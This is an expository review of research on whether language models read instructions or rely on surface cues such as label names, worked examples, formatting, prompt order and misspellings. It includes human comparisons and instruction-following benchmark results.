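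If models have trouble finding the important parts of a definition, stating those parts plainly should help, and should help small models most. Yin and colleagues rewrote each definition as a short form with entries for the input, the action and the output. On the 119 official test tasks, this raised T5-Large's score by 3.3 points and T5-XL's by 1.5. An extra training stage, in which the models practised producing the entries from worked examples, added about half a point to each score.

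### Definitions reduced to the answers

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, worked on the same collection at about the same time and went further. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on original, simplified or empty definitions. The simplified definition for a classification task was only a list of the labels, and generation tasks got no definition. For example, a definition that asks which of two sentences makes a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Each prompt also had two worked examples.

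Models trained and tested with simplified definitions scored almost the same as models given the originals, whether they had trained on 10 examples per task or 800. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' results for T5-Large, where removing only the label definitions lowered the overall score by less than a point. But the same change lowered T5-XL's score by more than six points.

In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with one that the collection marks as wrong, with the right form but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training examples per task, models trained on these false examples did about as well as models trained on true ones. With 200 or more, they did slightly worse. False examples in the test prompts did lower performance, mostly on analogy tasks such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". So the models did use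 the relation between question and answer in the example, but they had not learned to do so from training on true examples.

Most of the improvement from instruction tuning seemed to come from learning what kind of answer to give. Before tuning, T5 gave a valid label on classification tasks 27% of the time and had an exact-match score of 12.8%. Training on one example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Guessing at random among the valid labels scores 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, the model's exact-match score reached 52%, so random guessing among valid labels would achieve about 76% of the gain over the untuned model.

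Part of this effect comes from scoring freely written answers. When Kung and Peng restricted outputs to the permitted labels, T0's classification score rose from 34.0%, well below random guessing, to 51.3%, well above it. Their own model, trained on 10 examples per task, rose from 44.3% to 47.1%. Rank classification, the usual method for evaluating T0, already restricts answers to the permitted labels, so producing valid labels cannot alone explain the original T0 results.

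### What the worked examples supply

Both studies put worked examples in the prompt, and these may supply what a damaged definition lacks. Two examples show the length and form of the answer, the kind of input, and in a two-class task possibly the full set of labels. A definition that repeats this information will seem useless when it is deleted. The finding that generation tasks need no definition is the most open to this objection, because the examples were the model's only information about those tasks.

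Kung and Peng ran two further checks. Because T0's training prompts contain no worked examples, they retrained the 3-billion-parameter T0 with simplified prompts that kept only the labels for classification and nothing for generation. It scored 60.7, against 61.9 with the original prompts. This is the smallest T0 and the least sensitive to wording, so the result is weak evidence about larger versions. They also tested LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model, and Alpaca, a version of it tuned on varied written requests. After training on the collection, both lost only about three points when the definitions were simplified. But when Alpaca received no such training and only its test prompts changed, its generation score dropped from 44.4 to 34.8 despite the worked example, while its classification score fell by only 3.4 points.

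Researchers had disagreed since the previous year about what models take from examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 labelled examples in the prompt (demonstrations) and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, nearly every model lost 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained on many tasks with examples in the prompt, lost less than a point. Even when every label was wrong, it kept 92% of the benefit of the examples on classification and all of it on multiple choice.

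Other changes did more harm. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and separating the texts from their labels left little or no benefit from the examples. MetaICL was again the extreme case, keeping 95% of the gain on classification with unrelated sentences and randomly assigned labels. Min and colleagues suspect that training on many tasks encourages a model to exploit the simplest features of the examples. They expect instructions to work the same way, helping a model "recover the capacity it already has" without teaching it anything new about the task.

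### When correct labels matter

The result depended heavily on how Min and colleagues measured it. For classification they relied largely on the channel method, which measures how probable the text is given each label. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) tested 17 datasets with the ordinary direct method, which measures how probable each label is given the text. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of wrong labels, which implies a drop of about 31 points from all correct to all wrong. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did 80 points better with correct labels than with wrong ones. Most of the tasks where the labels hardly mattered were ones the model did very poorly on. Averaging over many such tasks makes the labels look unimportant, just as Webson and Pavlick's pronoun questions made the wording look unimportant.

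Reversing all the labels gives the model a consistent rule that it can follow or resist, whereas random labels are noise that a good reader might reasonably disregard. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class with reversed labels and scored them against the true labels, so a model that adopted the reversed rule should fall well below 50%. Small models stayed near or above 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of 2022, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend with size in other model families, with and without instruction tuning.

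Jerry Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a pretrained model from Google, with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points, so it was better at learning a new name for a class. But instruction tuning also made the models less likely to give up a label's familiar meaning. When the labels were reversed, accuracy below chance meant that a model had followed the reversal. PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Fine-tuning can change a label's meaning more easily than examples in a prompt can. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models given examples of a reversed yes/no task in the prompt had severe trouble with it, and models fine-tuned on the task did much better.

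Current small models show both patterns. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 averaged 69.5% over eight datasets with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labeled examples and 52.8% with eight whose labels were reversed, so correct labels clearly mattered. The exception was a dataset of duplicate questions, where the model scored only 40.6% without examples. Even reversed examples raised its accuracy there to 71.6%, so they must have conveyed something besides the labels.

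Models also infer the permitted answers from the labels they see. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave six models eight examples that all carried the same label, then asked about items from a different category. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% for the shuffled control. Qwen3-8B fell from 42% to zero when the eighth label was changed to match the other seven. This sharp drop suggests that one differing label is enough to keep another answer available to the model, though a person given eight identical answers might also wonder what the task was. Even correct and varied examples don't always help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the text of examples while keeping their answers correct, and found that this could substantially reduce accuracy, especially in smaller models.

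### Whether a list of labels is form or meaning

The label results can support either side of the debate. Kung and Peng count the label space as a superficial pattern, but a list of permitted answers is part of what an instruction means, and sometimes most of it. "Entailment, neutral, contradiction" identifies the task to anyone who knows the field, and "1 star" to "5 stars" nearly identifies its task even to people outside it. "Label: 1. Label: 2." shows only the form of the reply. Neither 2023 study separated informative lists from uninformative ones, so a model that uses a label list could be copying a format or reading a very short description of the task.

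Replacing the category names with neutral ones can show whether a model relies on the names or reads the definitions, because only a model that reads the definitions should still classify well. He, Brandt and colleagues ran this test in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models sorted news reports into 15 kinds of political event, such as aid, threat and protest, using an expert codebook (a set of category definitions). After the researchers renamed the categories LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, models given short definitions scored 0.57 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Models given labelled examples but no definitions scored 0.15. With the original names, models given short definitions had an accuracy of 0.61, so they could do most of the task from the definitions alone.

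Adding definitions to the original category names also helped. Macro-averaged F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases as well. This goes against the finding that a 770-million-parameter model needs only the label list.

He and colleagues then attached each definition to the wrong familiar name, so that the correct label for reports of protests, for instance, became MOBILIZE. F1 fell to between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the prompting method. The models could use a definition when the name was blank but not when the name contradicted it. The researchers acknowledge that the drop may have another cause, because parts of the prompt still used the old names and so gave the models conflicting guidance.

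Reading was also uneven with the original codebook. Reversing the order of its entries changed 21% of the answers but barely affected overall accuracy. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had proposed this check because the order of the entries should not affect the answers of a model that understands the codebook.

### Definitions against names and examples in newer models

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the reassignment with ten rearrangements on three collections of political texts. They counted how often a model chose the label that the new definitions required and how often it chose the original one. Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 10.8% of protest reports (random choice among the 8 categories would give 12.5%), 12.9% of reports of violence in Pakistan (8.3% for 12 categories) and 3.2% of sentences from party platforms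 (2.0% for 49 categories). The model chose the original label for 55.8%, 20.9% and 30.3% of these texts, respectively, and most of its remaining answers were other valid labels.

Using a larger model helped only in part. In a smaller test with a single rearrangement and 200 texts per collection, Llama-3.3-70B followed the definitions for 24.5% of the texts in the first two collections and none in the third. Fine-tuning on the original annotations increased agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 points in all six combinations of model and collection, but reliably increased agreement with the new definitions in only one, by 2 points. It also improved ordinary accuracy, so a model can become better at a task without relying more on the written rules.

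Worked examples could get a model to use new labels when changed definitions could not. Mishra and colleagues retrieved the training texts most similar to each new text and placed them in the prompt. When every definition was paired with a new label but the examples kept their old ones, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new labels was about 0.02. When the examples also carried the new labels, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. The definitions and texts were the same in both cases, so the examples' labels caused the increase.

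This does not necessarily contradict Min and colleagues, whose examples were a random sample. The examples here were close neighbours of the text in question, and a neighbour's label is good evidence for the right answer. On the two collections where retrieval helped most, a simple vote among the neighbours, without a language model, gave 74% to 93% of retrieval's improvement. The model may therefore have been copying labels more than learning a rule.

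Commercial models built for choosing between options also respond to some parts of a prompt more than others. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested models that read a text and estimate how likely each listed answer is to be right. One task was to choose a software tool from a catalogue with invented names. With the names alone, a model called Jev was right 5.8% of the time. Adding one-line descriptions raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points and that of six other models by 17 to 40. When the names were clear, descriptions changed Jev's accuracy by a point or less. Personas, politeness and capital letters changed accuracy by no more than 2 points.

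The pattern matches the split between seen and unseen labels in Yin and colleagues' work. "Yes" is a familiar word, but it gives a model as little information about the task as an invented brand name does, so a description is useful in both cases. When the name is clear, the description adds little and a model may ignore it, which does no harm unless the name and description conflict.

Instructions can also matter when the prompt already lists the answers. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) removed the task instructions from multiple-choice examination questions and found significantly lower scores in five of six combinations of test and label style (letters, numbers or Roman numerals). Scores also varied more between label styles without instructions.

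The codebook studies tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so they cannot show whether a familiar name still overrides a definition in the strongest models. They also lack a human comparison. He and colleagues did not give the rearranged codebook to human coders, who might also write PROTEST for a protest after being told to call it MOBILIZE.

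## How people respond to the same irrelevant and misleading prompts

The competing views first disagree about how a reader who understood a bad prompt would respond to it. For example, a prompt might contain a news passage, a remark about single-family zoning, a sentence in quotation marks followed by a question mark, and the options "Yes" and "No". If a competent reader would be lost, a model that answers well must be relying on something other than the words. But if the reader would ignore the remark and guess that the question is whether the passage supports the sentence, the model's good score is no evidence against understanding.

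Webson and Pavlick expected the reader to be lost. They assumed that people would do NLI better with instructive templates than with misleading, irrelevant or null ones. In 2023, Webson and colleagues checked these three assumptions by giving the templates to people, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*

### One question per person

The study used 194 test items, made by lightly editing 22 of the original templates and filling them with easy examples picked by hand. Of these, 60 were instructive, 50 misleading, 60 irrelevant and 24 null. Crowd workers in the United States each answered "Yes" or "No" to one test item, without feedback, and then answered four control items, two on NLI and two on one of the other tasks. Only the first answer counted in the main results, because people who see a series of similar questions may start guessing what the researchers want.

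The researchers excluded 93 of the 597 respondents as careless because they finished all five questions in less than about 33 seconds, one standard deviation below the average of 127 seconds. The other 504 gave an average of 2.6 answers per test item, or roughly 13 for each misleading template.

For the misleading templates, the researchers chose only examples where the stated task and NLI have opposite answers. One item looked like this:

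- Passage: a statement that male rabbits are called bucks and female rabbits are called does, as with deer
- Question: whether the passage and the next sentence contain "lots of similar words"
- Sentence: "A Female rabbit is called a buck?"

Most of the sentence's words also appear in the passage, so the answer to the stated question is yes. The passage contradicts the sentence, so the NLI answer is no. A person's answer therefore shows which task they did, provided they can do both. On such items, an NLI score of 0% means the person always did the stated task, and 100% means they always did NLI.

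T0++, Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (June 2023 version) answered the same items. Flan-T5 was trained on NLI, but T0++ was not.

### Irrelevant remarks

People did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, contrary to the assumption that they would do worse. The table gives NLI accuracy in percent for one irrelevant template and one misleading template.

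| Template | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: a remark about Middle English inflections | 79 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 75 |
| Misleading: "Does that have the same meaning as" | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Each irrelevant template had 12 examples, so one example changes a score by about eight points. No model in the first row differs from people by more than an example or two. People's scores also varied much less across irrelevant templates than the models' scores did. When the text contained no usable instruction, people apparently did NLI by default. Webson and colleagues conclude that the same tendency in models is "likely more a feature than a bug".

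People score almost as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, so the best-known part of the original argument, that the smaller T0 scored equally with both, no longer counts against the model. The drop in T0++'s original zero-shot scores with irrelevant templates, which had looked like sensitivity to meaning, was partly a failure to make a sensible guess that people make easily.

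### Instructions for a different task

People mostly followed the instructions in a misleading template. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, they judged exactly that and scored 0% on natural language inference (NLI). T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% with the same template, which means they answered "yes" every time, as if asked whether one text entailed the other. Unfamiliarity with the question is an unlikely explanation for T0++, because T0's training included paraphrase detection.

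Across all the misleading templates, T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do NLI regardless of the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 came closer to people overall, but its scores varied greatly between templates. Its failure in the table is one of the extreme cases. Webson and colleagues think more pretraining, better fine-tuning data or training on human feedback may have narrowed the gap, but OpenAI had published too little about the two GPT models to tell.

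The misleading templates are now stronger evidence against the models than they were in the original study, which only assumed how people would respond. The controls support this. Among the 384 people who got both NLI controls right, the pattern was nearly the same, so difficulty with NLI does not explain the low scores. Among the 238 who got both of the other controls right, NLI scores with misleading templates were much lower still. This second check is partly circular because it selects people who follow unusual instructions. It also shows that fewer than half of the 504 people followed such instructions perfectly.

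The models' scores also need some caution, because under most of the misleading templates all five test examples had the same correct answer. For example, the answer to the grammar question as written was always yes and the NLI answer was always no, while the paraphrase question had the reverse. A model that always said "yes" would therefore seem to follow the grammar template every time and the paraphrase template never. Such a bias could explain part of GPT-4's variation between templates. It is a less plausible explanation for people's responses, because their control items reversed the answers.

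### Whether NLI is simply the natural guess

NLI may be an unusually easy task to guess. Almost anyone shown a passage, then a statement and a choice of "Yes" or "No", would guess that the question is whether the statement is true. It is much less clear that a person shown a film review and a remark about zoning would guess that the task is to rate the reviewer's sentiment. People's ability to cope with irrelevant templates may therefore not extend to other tasks. If it doesn't, it can't be used on those tasks to defend models that also do well with irrelevant templates.

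For misleading templates, the limitation has the opposite effect. If people naturally do NLI when given two texts, they have to override that tendency to follow an instruction to do something else. Webson and colleagues argue that this makes NLI the hardest test of whether people follow instructions, and that people passed it.

Punctuation may also have helped people guess, as it helped ALBERT and the smaller T0. As Webson and Pavlick had assumed, people did worse with null templates, which lack the quotation marks and question mark found in every irrelevant template. The 2023 experiment did not remove these marks from the irrelevant templates shown to people, so some answers that seem to be sensible guesses about the researchers' intentions could be responses to the punctuation.

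Many crowd workers have taken part in earlier language studies, some of them probably about NLI, and may have brought habits from that work. In a pilot with 29 people who reported no such experience, the misleading templates lowered NLI scores far more than in an earlier pilot that did not check the experience of its 67 participants. The inexperienced group also did better on the controls. The researchers considered these small pilots inconclusive and did not screen for experience in the main study. If the pattern is real, practice at a task makes people respond to misleading prompts a little more like T0++ does.

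### People who get feedback

Most of the original results came from models that had seen labelled examples, but participants in the main human experiment saw none. A small pilot partly addressed this difference. Undergraduates answered 32 items that all used the same template, and eight of them learned after each answer whether it was correct for the NLI task.

Participants given the zoning remark did almost as well as the one given a proper instruction, whether or not they received feedback. With the paraphrase template, the person without feedback kept judging whether the sentences were paraphrases. The person with feedback soon switched to natural language inference (NLI) and noticed that the second sentence did not have to cover everything in the passage. A model's high few-shot score under a misleading template is therefore not evidence that it reads prompts differently from people.

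Participants responded to the grammar template in more varied ways. One participant with feedback was confused throughout and scored much lower, while another worked out that the real question was whether the statement was true according to the passage. Without feedback, participants noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to doubt the instruction. One decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement" and answered accordingly. T0++ had answered in much the same way, but the participant reached that reading after many suspiciously easy items, whereas T0++ saw each item separately and had no such pattern to go on.

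The pilot had so few participants that it can only show that such readings occur. Webson and colleagues judge that instruction-tuned models largely match people in the few-shot setting, where both have examples to learn from, but fall short in the zero-shot setting. They consider the few-shot setting the more natural test because people in most experiments get some practice first, but they don't think researchers should ignore the zero-shot failures.

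### Instructions that go against trained habits

Only the misleading templates clearly separated people from models in the experiment. To follow them, a reader must set aside the usual task, and later researchers have built larger tests of this ability. Webson and colleagues cite an early example by Jang and colleagues (2022), who gave models negated instructions on nine datasets of questions and sentence-completion tasks. The models performed well below 13-year-olds.

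*Inverse IFEval* (2025) covers a wider range of habits, with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers listed the conventions that human annotators follow when preparing training data, then wrote questions that reverse them. One question asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or separate paragraphs. Another gives ten easy general-knowledge questions and tells the model to get exactly five right. A language model grades the answers, and its grades agreed with those of human experts 98% of the time.

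The table gives English scores for three of the eight question types. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only one reasons at length before answering.

| Model | All eight types | Unusual formatting | Wrong answers on purpose | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
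| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 34.8 |

Reasoning raised Qwen3's scores for unusual formatting and deliberate errors by more than 35 points each, but lowered its score on faulty questions from 35 to 6. These questions contain a mistake but no strange instruction. In one, the model has to calculate how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days at rates of 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good reader points out the mistake instead of choosing an option. The overall score therefore combines two abilities that people showed in the 2023 experiment, following an odd instruction and seeing past a defective one, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

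Some later models do somewhat better. *Seed2.0*, a release page from ByteDance Seed, one of the groups behind the benchmark, reports scores of 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9 for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for GPT-5.2. The page doesn't separate the two languages, but o3 had scored within a point of 76 in both, so the best result had risen by about five points.

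A model can score well on any such test partly by luck, because it sometimes complies with a rule it would have followed anyway. The 2023 experiment avoided this problem by choosing items with opposite answers. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) used a different method for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. They ran tasks with a rule withheld, recorded the agents' default behaviour, and labelled the rules that opposed it. Where they had no usable record, they assigned the labels by judgment.

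All 12 models did worse on the rules that opposed their defaults. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of the opposing ones, and GPT-5.5 followed 83.1% and 77.0%. The average gap was 5.8 points, but the total includes the opposing rules, which make up about 52% of the judgments. The average gap between the opposing rules and the rest is therefore roughly 12 points. Rules that oppose a default could also be harder to carry out, which may explain some of this gap.

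In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how each model formats its answer to each question when the prompt doesn't mention formatting, and treated this as the model's habit for that question. An instruction opposes the habit if it forbids something in that answer, such as a bulleted list, or requires something missing from it. The researchers put the same instruction into several prompts alongside other instructions, and counted a success only if the model complied every time. Kimi K3 succeeded with 80.2% of individual instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 78.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 63.7%. For sets of three instructions, Kimi K3 had the best rate, 50.0%.

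These rates exaggerate the influence of habit, because the researchers kept the harder prompts and counted a single lapse as failure. In a separate comparison that isolates the effect better, Qwen3.6-27B received one demand at a time and met 86.8% of those that opposed its usual format and 91.3% of those that agreed with it. Habit thus accounted for 4.5 points, and most failures would have occurred without it. Qwen3.5-9B met all the demands in a prompt 52.8% of the time, and 65.2% of the time when the researchers added a general reminder to list the requirements and check the answer against them. The model therefore probably understood many of the demands it had failed to meet without the reminder.

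The newest agents still break instructions of this kind, though some do so rarely. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that people might delegate, took tasks that a reference model could already do and added instructions about how to behave. Agents most often broke instructions about what to say and how to present it, when to ask the user for clarification, and which procedures to follow. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about clarification, the lowest rate of any model. In the multi-turn tasks, annotators kept adding instructions until the reference model failed, so the violation rates there are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often they would fail in ordinary use.

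## What happens when the format changes and the meaning stays

If a model acts on what its prompt means, its answers should not depend on whether a colon or a space follows the word "Passage". Researchers ran this test on a large scale in 2023, and language models failed it badly. Later work has tried to work out why layout matters and how much of the effect comes from how evaluators score the answers.

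### Measuring sensitivity to format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that generates many versions of the same prompt. Each field of a prompt has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a slot for the data. The tool varies the separators, the spacing between fields and the capitalisation of the descriptors. It also numbers any options in one of six styles, including 1, A and Roman numerals, with various brackets. Two formats count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but not to a version that starts with "Text". If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

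The measure of sensitivity is the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst:

spread = max accuracy(pᵢ) − min accuracy(pᵢ), over the formats p₁ … pₙ

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread needs far fewer because it concentrates its tests on the formats likely to be the best or worst. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the true accuracy, based on the answers so far. In every round it draws a random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 more items, and updates that format's distribution. After using half of its budget, it searches for the worst format in the same way, reusing the results it already has. With 51,200 answers, its estimate came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points when the same budget was divided evenly among the formats.

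Sclar and colleagues tested models, mainly from the open Llama-2 and Falcon families, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama-2 setting, and the largest spread for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was 76 points. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. Models remained sensitive to format even when they were larger, were given more examples or were instruction-tuned.

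Some single changes made an enormous difference:

| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer" removed | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Space added after a double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Sentences labelled A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" put in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the first row is to sort stereotypes into four types, so random guessing would score about 25%. When the model scored 4.3%, it was probably giving nearly every passage the same wrong label. These are extreme cases, though. Of the single changes that Sclar and colleagues sampled, 11% altered accuracy by five points or more.

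Part of the spread is luck, because it compares the best score with the worst. If ten formats were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still beat the worst by about 4.5 points on 1,000 items at 70% accuracy. Every format gets the same items, so the actual errors overlap, and chance contributes less than that, too little to explain spreads of 15 points.

The spread can also miss sensitivity. Suppose that template A gets only the first of two questions right and template B gets only the second. Both score 50%, so the spread is zero, although the choice of template decided the result on both questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, therefore compares the gap between template averages with the average gap between the best and worst template on each item:

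interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between template averages) ÷ (average gap within an item)

The fraction is 1 in the example. It averaged 54% over 11 datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so comparing average scores hides more than half of the variation. It was above 70% on ANLI and WiC. These high values may partly reflect a lack of competence, because both datasets are difficult for small models, and a model that was almost guessing would also change its answers from template to template.

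### Familiar wording

One proposed cause is that models do better with language they met often in pretraining. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For a text of t tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ))

If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that splits its probability equally among four tokens at every step.

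In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found that, across a wide range of tasks, reasonable prompts with lower perplexity work better than those with higher perplexity. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on Chinese reviews and social media posts. They put a short phrase before each text and had RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model, choose the word that completed the phrase, such as "very" or "not" before "pleased". They used only texts of 14 or 15 words, because longer texts tend to get lower perplexity whatever they contain. The table gives perplexity, then accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

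| Phrase | Film reviews | Social media | Takeaway reviews | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very/not pleased | 24.6 / 57.1 | 19.8 / 61.8 | 16.4 / 67.8 | 14.1 / 73.1 |
| extremely/less pleased | 28.8 / 56.7 | 22.3 / 58.4 | 19.7 / 69.7 | 16.9 / 67.5 |
| very/not good | 40.9 / 51.0 | 30.4 / 51.2 | 23.3 / 53.2 | 18.5 / 55.7 |
| yellow/green black | 71.0 / 51.3 | 44.5 / 50.9 | 36.1 / 48.5 | 28.6 / 50.5 |

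Within each column, accuracy falls as perplexity rises, with one small exception each for film and takeaway reviews. Perplexity also lets a user choose a template without labelled data. With handwritten templates and RoBERTa, choosing the template with the lowest perplexity beat choosing one at random on all eight datasets that Lu and colleagues tried, by up to 12.6 points. With automatically generated templates, it did so on six.

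The last row of the table is weak evidence about form, because "yellow black" is irrelevant to sentiment as well as unfamiliar. Familiarity also does not easily explain the effects of punctuation. If it did, the same formats should suit the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, which had the same pretraining data. But when one format beat another on the smaller model, it also did so on the larger one only 57% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

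### The order of passage, question and options

Some sensitivity to format comes from the way a model processes text. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models reading-comprehension prompts with the same content in two orders. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them.

All 21 are decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots. Each token in these models can draw information only from the tokens before it, a restriction called causal attention. If the options come before the passage, the model has to represent them without any information from the passage, and it can compare the two only at the end, when it chooses an answer.

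Ok and Lee also tested two other explanations for why models do worse when the passage comes last, and the results fit neither. The first was that passage-last prompts are rare in training. If so, instruction tuning should widen the gap between passage-first and passage-last prompts, and examples in the passage-last order should close it. But the gap was nearly the same in nine pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, and five examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second was that models forget options in the middle of a prompt, but when asked to repeat the options, they recalled them at least as well as in the passage-first order.

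The evidence for causal attention is stronger. Flan-T5, whose encoder attends in both directions, had a gap of 2.3 points, and encoder-only models such as BERT had almost none. Deleting the passage from the passage-last prompts hardly changed the scores of decoder-only models, so they apparently made little use of it. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points. Having the models write out their reasoning first roughly halved the gap.

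Causal attention may not be the whole explanation. Ok and Lee copied the options' internal states from the passage-first prompts into the passage-last ones, which should have supplied most of the missing information, but accuracy rose by only 6.0 points. The models with encoders also differ from the others in size and training. To the extent that the account is right, causal attention limits when a model can use the passage, which is different from being unable to understand it. This limit should have little effect on T0 and BART0, because their encoders read in both directions.

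### Misspelled words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, studied typing errors, which people can usually read without trouble. They altered 10% of the words in each prompt, by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapping two letters ("meltde"), and compared these errors with added filler such as "um". Filler did almost no harm. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean prompts, 84.0% with filler, 70.6% with replaced letters and 56.9% with swapped letters.

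Their explanation is that a misspelling splits a familiar word into rare tokens, which draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention away from the words that matter. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, the altered tokens took 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhu and colleagues then repaired parts of the models' processing to see what would restore accuracy on GSM8K. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the original tokens recovered 56% of the loss. Restoring only the original attention pattern made the loss 41% larger, and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring attention alone increased the loss in three of the four models, so misdirected attention can't be the whole cause. The fragments themselves carry the wrong content, which correcting the attention doesn't fix.

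A control for prompt length gave weaker support. On 500 problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with wrong keys and 66.2% with neutral padding of the same length, a difference of only ten problems. It scored 68.2% with swapped letters, better than with padding. A regression on 4,160 examples is more convincing because broken tokens predicted which answers became wrong even after controlling for length.

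Typing errors can also change the meaning. Zhu and colleagues found that most GSM8K failures involved numbers. If an error changes a digit, even a careful person can't recover the original, so part of the performance loss isn't due to format sensitivity.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Scoring rules can make a model look more sensitive to a prompt's format than it is. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a story is "50 years", and the model replies "50 years" with one template and "Fifty years" with another. Both answers are right, but a common rule scores replies by the words they share with the reference. The second reply and the reference are each two words long and share only "years", so precision and recall are both 1/2. The F1 score is therefore 0.5, half the first reply's score.

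Rank classification can make a similar mistake. Take a multiple-choice question whose answer is B and a template that asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". The model is about to write "I", perhaps with a probability of 0.97, which leaves very little for the bare letters. If A gets 0.012 and B gets 0.008, the evaluator records A, even if the model would have gone on to choose B. (The probabilities are invented.)

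Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored most of the answers twice, once by fixed rules or likelihood and once by asking another language model whether the reply matched the reference. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With another model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't differ by more than about 2.5, so 17 is probably a typo for 1.7.) The judge also reduced the deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer training doesn't explain the improvement.

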